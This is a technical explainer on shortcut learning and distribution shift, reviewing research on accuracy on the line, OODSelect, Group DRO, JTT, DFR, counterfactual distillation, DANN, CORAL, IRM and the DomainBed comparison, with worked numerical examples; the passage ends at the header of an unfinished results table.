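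*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation can bend the usual linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data into a moon-shaped curve. The curve for agreement between models then lay above the curve for accuracy, so estimating accuracy from agreement, which requires no labels, would overestimate it. This method is therefore least reliable when models have learned a spurious correlation.

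### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

The mild shift in the table weakens the link between background and label from 95% to 92%, but the background is still the better cue. Models that rely on it more score higher on both tests, and the models' scores fall on a line. Anyone who used this shift as a robustness test would conclude that the shortcut does no harm.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks are of this kind. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shifted data do not include changes in spurious correlations that would hurt a model relying on them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives two ways a shift can hurt such a model. The correlation can reverse, or it can become weak enough relative to the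 noise. In the cow example, once the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, the animal rule is more accurate and the upward line disappears.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, vanishes when a benchmark meets their conditions for testing reliance on shortcuts. A strong correlation therefore suggests that a benchmark can't test for shortcuts, and they found that most of the leading datasets still show one. This could also explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully run ordinary training matches specialised methods, because a method that removes shortcuts has little chance of winning on benchmarks where shortcuts still improve accuracy.

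Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic, to build better benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also advise against averaging results over several datasets, because the average hides the results from the few informative ones.

A misspecified benchmark can still be a fair test of average accuracy. If a second hospital also treats most collapsed lungs with chest drains before taking the X-ray, a model that detects the drains will score well there. But a correlation can hold on average in every hospital and still fail for the same minority of patients, such as those whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated. This is a weakness in some researchers' view that correlations lasting across places aren't spurious.

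### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients. Model B is more accurate than Model A on both the developer's data and the hospital's patients overall.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 common cases | 70% (560 correct) | 80% (640 correct) |
| 200 unusual cases | 60% (120 correct) | 40% (80 correct) |
| All 1,000 cases | 68% | 72% |

The hospital gains 80 correct answers on the common cases and loses 40 on the unusual ones. Overall accuracy rises by four points, but accuracy on the unusual cases, which make up one patient in five, falls by twenty points. The two overall scores don't reveal this drop, and a plot of many such models would show accuracy on the line, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

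With labelled groups, the hospital could simply check each one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find such cases when nobody knows the groups in advance. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
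2. Run every model on the new data and record, for each model and each example, whether the answer was right.
3. Choose how many examples to select. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen number.
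4. Repeat for other sizes, and look for the largest subset on which the correlation is −0.3 or lower.

Step 3 uses 60% of the models. Another 20% are used to choose the best version of the selection, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to six datasets, one of which they split by hospital. The correlation in the table is Pearson's, which measures how closely points follow a straight line and runs from −1 to 1. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so outliers affect it less.

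| New data | Examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
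| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The subsets were partly interpretable. In the wildlife data, the selected bobcat photos often showed the animal half hidden or in infrared, while the rejected ones mostly showed it centred and in daylight, like the training images. In the X-ray data, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area.

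The negative correlation in the experiment means that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the subset. At −0.3, in-distribution accuracy accounts for only about 9% of the variation between models in subset accuracy, so the best model overall need not be the worst on the subset. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, where she says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This can happen, but the correlation doesn't show how often it does.

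A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. In the X-ray data, overall accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy even though the subset covers 77% of the images. Accuracy on the other 23% must therefore have risen by more than three times as many points as it fell on the subset, so the loss on the subset could be consistent but fairly small. The online comments are a stronger case, because both kinds of correlation are clearly negative for nearly half the data.

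### Does choosing the subset create the result?

OODSelect searches for examples on which the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data fails, so finding some is less surprising than finding that it fails on a group chosen in advance. Selecting examples by model errors can itself distort the relationship. Taori and colleagues saw this with ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored close to chance, while accuracy rose sharply among stronger models, so the trend line bent at that network's accuracy on familiar data.

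Salaudeen and colleagues anticipated much of this objection and ran several checks:

- **New models.** The inverse relation also appeared in models that had played no part in the selection. It weakened but persisted on the X-rays when the two sets of models came from different families of architecture.
- **Random subsets.** Examples picked at random kept the strong positive correlation of the full data.
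- **Difficult examples.** If the method had merely found hard or mislabelled images, choosing the most often misclassified ones should have given the same result. Their correlation was mostly close to zero. The slides from hospital 5 are an exception, with −0.51 for the 500 hardest.
- **Distance from the training data.** Choosing the images that looked least like the training images did not find the inverse relation either.
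- **Overlap.** They selected each subset size separately, yet subsets of different sizes shared far more examples than chance would produce.

They also report that rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. This holds for the X-rays, the comments and three other rows, but the rank correlation is positive for the hospital 5 slides and the sketches. In those two cases, a few unusual models may account for much of the apparent reversal.

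The checks make it unlikely that the result is a fluke of particular models. But it might not recur on new examples, because the final test used the same images used to select the subset. The figures don't show that better models would do worse on 770 of the next 1,000 patients at that hospital. To test whether the result recurs, researchers would have to describe the subset in advance, for example as patients with a certain pleural condition, and then collect new cases that fit the description. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to produce such descriptions automatically with language and image models, but the results were inconsistent.

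Labelling differences could also explain the result without a shortcut. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned the training hospitals' conventions well would be scored as wrong wherever the new hospital labels the same finding differently. The models most accurate on the training hospitals' data would then do worst on those images. The check on difficult examples handles random labelling errors better than consistent differences of this kind.

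The inverse relation is also specific to models trained on the original data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that link images with text, without further training, and found that accuracy on the selected examples rose with accuracy on the familiar data (correlations of 0.62 or more). They don't regard this as proof of robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on either set and their training data may have included both.

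The paper therefore shows that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can be strongly correlated overall even when the correlation reverses within large groups of cases, but not how often this happens in use. The conference abstract's claim that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of example is about as strong as the evidence supports, whereas the preprint claims that it "is often an artifact". A hospital would also struggle to use the method as a routine check before adopting a model, because the method requires correct labels for the new cases and hundreds of trained models.

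## Does training for the worst-served group work?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the result. Developers who know which groups a model is likely to fail can change the objective so that the worst-off group counts most. The best-known method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), raised worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points on standard benchmarks. But it needs a group label for every training example, and the gains shrink when a group has very few examples.

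### How Group DRO works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of a label and a suspected shortcut. The cow and camel photographs would form four groups: each animal on each background. Group DRO then looks for the parameters θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

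min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss of model θ on group g) ]

The loss rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Minimising the largest group loss also protects against every mixture of the groups, because a mixture's average loss can't exceed the worst group's loss. It doesn't protect against cases that belong to none of the groups.

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and repeat three steps:

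1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its current loss), where η is a step size.
2. Divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with each group's gradient multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a partly trained model relies on the background, and the 50 photographs with swapped backgrounds are 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. Each group has a weight of 0.25, and η is 1. The table's last column gives the slope of each group's loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the model relies more on the background.

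| Group | Photographs | Loss | 0.25 × exp(loss) | New weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.117 | −0.10 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.117 | −0.10 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 1.5 | 1.120 | 0.476 | +0.78 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 1.0 | 0.680 | 0.289 | +0.63 |

Ordinary training weights each group by its number of photographs, which gives a combined slope of −0.06. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the model relies slightly more on the background. Group DRO's new weights give a slope of +0.53, so the model relies on the background less. If the background's weight in the model starts at 1.00 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of ordinary training moves it to 1.006 and one step of Group DRO moves it to 0.947.

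The algorithm works on small batches of examples and takes less than 5% longer per pass through the data than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it converges when the loss is convex, which is not the case for deep networks.

### Why a large network can defeat it

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets that later work adopted as standard. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with 95% of training birds on the matching background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and a model can use gender as a shortcut. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

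With the usual training settings, Group DRO didn't help on CelebA. The network was large enough to memorise its training images, including the rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group. This left Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, with almost nothing to improve. Worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training images and 41.1% on the test images.

The remedy was regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues tried raising the penalty on large weights to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and separately tried stopping training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

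| Training settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone made the worst group's results worse. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training leaves more errors on the rare cases because they barely affect the average. Group DRO shifts errors from the rare cases to the common ones, which lowers average accuracy by about one to three points.

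Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds with the weight penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

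Training for the worst-served group can help even when the groups don't match the shortcut exactly. When Sagawa and colleagues defined the CelebA groups by "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

Two conditions made these results easier to achieve than they would be in practice. The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, had equal numbers of each bird on each background, and Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be harder and noisier without this balance. Group DRO also assumes that a group's training examples are typical of it, which is doubtful for a group of 56 images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that existing robust methods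 fail when the minority group itself changes between training and test. It extends group DRO to train against shifts within each group as well, allowing for larger shifts in smaller groups.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive. Simpler methods that use the same labels often come close to Group DRO. *Subsampling* discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds that would leave 224 of the 4,795 images, so many developers instead keep all the data and draw from each group equally often. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, against 91.4% for Group DRO. On a language task it reached only 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%), apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

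Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training data. Developers first train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the examples it gets wrong, then train a second model with extra weight on those examples. This works if the first model's errors are mostly minority cases. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how often that happens. If the first model's answer matches the background on 98% of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, it misclassifies 49 of the 50 swapped ones and 19 of the 950 others, so 72% of its errors are minority cases. If its answer matches the background only 80% of the time, the share falls to 17%, and most of the extra weight goes to majority cases. JTT therefore depends on the first model relying on the shortcut. Developers still need group labels on the validation set to choose settings,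 including when to stop training the first model.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinary network often learns the right features but weights them badly. Developers train the network as usual, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Only this set needs group labels, and DFR works best if the network hasn't already been trained on those images.

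Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, compiled published worst-group accuracies for these methods, mostly from work that is now several years old.

| Method | Group labels for training data | Use of group labels on validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Equal sampling | All | Choosing settings | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | All | Choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
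| JTT | None | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | None | Refitting and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Each figure comes from a different research team's setup, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. Even ordinary training's score on Waterbirds varies, from 74.9% in this table to 63.3% in the comparison by Garg and colleagues and 60.0% in the original experiment with the usual settings. That spread is about as wide as the other methods' lead over ordinary training in the table, which is 12 to 18 points. The evidence from CelebA is stronger, because every other method there beats ordinary training by at least 34 points.

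DFR can need images that the network was not trained on. Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer of the same network twice, once on balanced training images and once on balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, whose smallest group has 1,387 training images, the difference was less than two percentage points.

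### A test with eight images per minority group

Most of these results come from datasets with ample validation data for the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens without it. ("Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues, is another name for shortcut learning.) They used five image tasks:

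- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square, where the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile in CelebA, where the shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA, where the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, where the shortcut is each hospital's colour cast.
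- **Follicles:** judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut is their size.

Delzer and Bender built two datasets of 1,000 images for each task except Follicles, which they used unchanged. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, it was evenly spread in one class and appeared in only 2% of the other. They trained on 800 images and validated on 200, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The validation set had the same skew as the training set, so validation results gave little warning of failure. On symmetric Camelyon17, ordinary training reached 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a balanced test set.

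They then applied five correction methods to the same biased networks. DFR refitted the last layer, and Group DRO continued the training of the whole network. The other three use *explainable AI*, techniques that show which features a model's decision depends on:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, then removes that direction from every image's activations.
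- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** uses an image generator to alter each image until the network changes its answer. A "teacher" then judges whether the true class has changed as well. If the generator only made a watermark bolder and the network switched to "smiling", the teacher marks the new image "not smiling". Images like this one join the training set, and the network's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

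The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, using the true group labels for every method except CFKD, which doesn't need them.

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
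| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

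Averaged over the nine rows, worst-group accuracy rose from 22% to 36% with DFR, 48% with either Group DRO or P-ClArC, 61% with RR-ClArC and 63% with CFKD. On the study's main measure, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, CFKD came first on six datasets and second on two. Delzer and Bender conclude that it was the most consistent method. It clearly failed only on asymmetric Camelyon17, where it left the mean unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the reason, partly because judging altered tissue images takes specialist knowledge.

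CFKD's lead may be partly due to the design of the test. Sidney Bender helped develop CFKD, and Ole Delzer co-authored a 2025 paper on it, so the study isn't an independent test of the method. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. In a hospital, a specialist would have to act as the teacher, and would make 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images with four altered versions each.

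Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO in unfavourable forms. They set aside no unseen images for DFR, because that would have left fewer for everything else, so for most tasks DFR refitted the last layer on 32 training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, which left almost no loss to learn from. Group DRO started from a network that had already memorised much of its data, the same condition under which it had failed in the original experiments. The study is good evidence that these methods struggle with so few examples, but weaker evidence about how they rank in general, since it trained only one starting network for each dataset.

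### When two images choose the model

Delzer and Bender used group accuracy on the validation set to choose settings or stopping points for every method except CFKD. When a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the mean of the four groups by 12.5 points. A corrected model with a true accuracy of 30% on that group will get both images right 9% of the time. If a developer tries 100 settings with this accuracy, and their errors are independent, about nine will get both images right.

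On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied near the start of the network, but best on the test images when applied at a layer in the middle. On Follicles, its chosen settings gave a mean group accuracy of 76.6%, and changing only how it calculated the shortcut's direction would have given 81.1%. The problem affected RR-ClArC most, because it has many settings and small changes to them altered its results drastically. Group DRO had only one main setting to tune, which probably made its results steadier.

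### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Developers can't label groups by a shortcut they don't know about. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is a method for finding shortcuts in a trained model. It maps the features of each image that contributed to the model's decision, then clusters similar maps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a valid reason for the answer. One cluster might contain images the model classified by the mouth, and another images it classified by the watermark.

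Delzer and Bender repeated their experiments with group labels from SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets and almost always had to draw the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering failed. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares. For symmetric Smiling, SpRAy placed 30 images in one minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. For Blond, it grouped images by background colour instead of gender, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it picked up a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast. The black bar and the background colour may be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers couldn't check without true labels for them.

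The table gives the mean group accuracy, averaged over the five datasets with usable SpRAy labels.

| Method | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The average loss is modest, but results varied widely. RR-ClArC fell by 11 points or more on two datasets and gained seven on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical. That gain must come from chance in training or model selection. The researchers also knew which shortcut they were searching for, which a hospital wouldn't, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their clusters.

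G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues describe in *npj Digital Medicine*, examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the clinic that took the image, it estimates how much the attribute reveals about the label and how easily an algorithm can detect the attribute in the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. The method works on images, text and tables, but it can rate only recorded attributes. It would have missed the chest drains in CheXNet's X-rays until a radiologist labelled them, whereas SpRAy can in principle reveal a feature that nobody has listed.

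### Methods that need no group labels

Several recent methods try to infer the groups during training. Garg and colleagues build a tree of classifiers. After a first round of training, correctly classified images go to an "easy" branch and misclassified images go to a "hard" one. Each branch gets its own classifier, and the process can repeat. On Waterbirds, the hard branch for landbirds captured 82% of the landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 7.3 on CelebA. Like JTT, the method depends on minority cases being hard to learn, and Garg and colleagues say it fails to isolate them otherwise.

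Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that a model's errors are a poor guide to which groups it serves badly, because it also makes errors on mislabelled or difficult images. Their method, CHORD, checks whether a suspected group also stands out in other pretrained networks that organise the same images differently. It uses each network to find a possible split of every class into typical and atypical images. CHORD then suppresses the difference between the two parts in the original model's features and checks whether misplaced images move back to their correct class. It gives the images that move back extra weight when it retrains the last layer. Li and colleagues report that CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks among the methods they compared that use no group labels. They also argue against relying on human labels, because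 the attribute that people annotate may not be the shortcut that the model uses.

Wang and colleagues' method, ProME, infers groups for the training data but still needs validation images with true group labels to refit its last layer. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. When the researchers varied how the first stage inferred and used the groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds differed by 12.2 points before the refit and by 1.25 points after it. The refit added between 10 and 22 points, so a modest number of images with true group labels largely made up for a weaker first stage.

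A method that trains without group labels still needs them for evaluation, because worst-group accuracy can't be calculated without knowing who is in each group. Benchmarks supply these labels because researchers chose the shortcut in advance. A hospital with no group labels could train Garg and colleagues' tree on its own images, but it couldn't directly check whether its worst-served patients were better off.

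## Does training for features shared across domains work?

Many datasets record which hospital, camera or country each example came from, even when nobody has labelled the groups on which a model might fail. Several methods use this record to look for features that are related to the label in the same way in every training domain. They assume that these features will keep that relation in a new domain, and that features whose relation varies are probably spurious. In comparisons that gave every method the same data and tuning effort, these methods rarely beat ordinary training.

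*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with cows. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries. A developer who shuffles the two collections together loses the evidence of that variation.

### Making domains look alike

One approach is to train a network whose internal features look the same in every domain. This would shrink the divergence term in the error bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, put the idea into practice with a network they call DANN, which has three parts:

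- The *feature extractor* turns an image into a list of numbers, the features.
- The *label predictor* uses the features to predict the label.
- The *domain classifier* uses the same features to guess which domain the image came from.

The label predictor and domain classifier each learn to reduce their own errors. The feature extractor learns to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier, using this update:

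θ ← θ − μ × (slope of label loss − λ × slope of domain loss)

θ stands for the extractor's weights, μ is the step size and λ controls how strongly training favors hiding the domain. Suppose that raising one weight would reduce both losses, with slopes of −0.2 for the label and −0.5 for the domain. If λ is 1, the combined slope is +0.3, so the weight falls, which helps hide the domain but reduces accuracy somewhat. If λ is 0.1, the combined slope is −0.15 and the weight rises. Developers can implement the minus sign with a *gradient reversal layer*, which passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −1.

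Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced the domain classifier with a formula. It compares the covariance matrices of the two domains, C₁ and C₂, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together:

CORAL loss = (sum of squared differences between the entries of C₁ and C₂) / 4d²

Here d is the number of features. If two features each have variance 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.8 in one domain and 0.2 in the other, the loss is 0.72 / 16 = 0.045. A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every image the same features, but those features would be useless. Sun and Saenko therefore add the usual label loss, and they choose the weight of the CORAL loss so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, this raised average accuracy in the new domain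 from 70.1% to 72.1%.

Matching covariances misses more complex differences between domains, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. Covariances also don't change when a constant is added to a feature, so later comparisons use a version of CORAL that matches feature averages too.

Both methods originally needed unlabelled images from the new domain. Developers who have none can match features across several training domains and hope that a new domain's features will also match.

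Matching the features can do harm when the share of each label differs between domains. In the screening example, 20% of the clinic's patients were ill, against 2% in the general practice. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any model that uses them must flag the same share of patients in each. Its error rates in the two places must then add up to at least 18%, however clearly the disease shows on the images. A variant called C-DANN avoids this by matching features separately within each label.

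### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, compares how features relate to the label instead of how common they are. It looks for features Φ on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training domain at once:

minimise the total loss of w on Φ over all training domains, subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in each domain

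This is hard to compute, because checking each condition means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, which folds the classifier into Φ and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. The number w multiplies all of the model's outputs. If scaling every output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope there isn't zero and training penalizes the model.

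Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

The table shows how the penalty separates two simple rules. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The colour rule outputs ±0.7, and the shape rule outputs ±0.5.

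| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, first training domain (colour 90% reliable) | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Loss, second training domain (colour 80% reliable) | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Slope, first training domain | −0.07 | 0 |
| Slope, second training domain | +0.07 | 0 |
| Loss, test domain (colour 10% reliable) | 1.305 | 0.375 |

Ordinary training selects the colour rule because its total training loss is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule. But the colour rule's outputs of 0.7 are underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, so IRM adds a penalty of λ × 0.0098 to its loss. IRM therefore selects the shape rule once λ exceeds about 24.5.

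In the experiment, a network with ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only greyscale images, and so couldn't use colour, reached 73.0% on the test domain.

Matching the overall distribution of features across domains wouldn't reliably remove the colour, because about half the images are red in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution within each label could do as well as IRM on this task, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

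IRM depends on the shortcut's strength varying between the training domains. If colour were 85% reliable in both, a colour rule with outputs of ±0.7 would have a slope of zero in each, so its penalty would be zero. Similarly, if chest drains accompany collapsed lungs equally often in every training hospital, the penalty doesn't discourage a model from using them. Splitting one dataset at random into two domains doesn't help, since both halves have the same correlations.

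### When IRM fails in theory

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), worked out how many training domains IRM needs. In their model, some features always relate to the label in the same way, while others, called environmental features, change between domains. If the input is a linear function of these features and data are unlimited, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the right one. A developer with images from five hospitals therefore couldn't rely on IRM if scanners, staff habits and patient mix differed in five or more independent ways.

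For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come very close to the minimum of the IRMv1 objective and still have almost zero accuracy where the environmental correlations reverse. This predictor behaves like the right one near the training data and like an ordinarily trained one far from them. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor.

IRMv1 can also fail because its penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In one case, shape is 90% reliable in every domain, while colour is 80% and 75% reliable in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. The test loss is 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for a predictor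 that meets IRMv1's zero-slope condition exactly.

That last predictor is too confident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree. These errors cancel in each training domain, so multiplying every output by the same number brings no improvement, and the slope is zero. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the errors affect confidence but not accuracy. Kamath and colleagues show that the problem can persist even with infinitely many training domains.

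### DomainBed's comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for this problem, tested on different datasets with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, and used it to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives. These included DANN, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which here gives extra weight to the training domain with the highest loss. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

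They also had to decide how to pick the best of the 20 settings without a validation set from the hidden domain. They tried three rules:

- **Training-domain validation:** set aside part of each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy there.
- **Leave one domain out:** train with each training domain omitted in turn, and choose the settings that do best on average on the omitted domains.
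- **Oracle:** choose the settings that do best on labelled images from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, because a developer wouldn't have those images.

The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains across all seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
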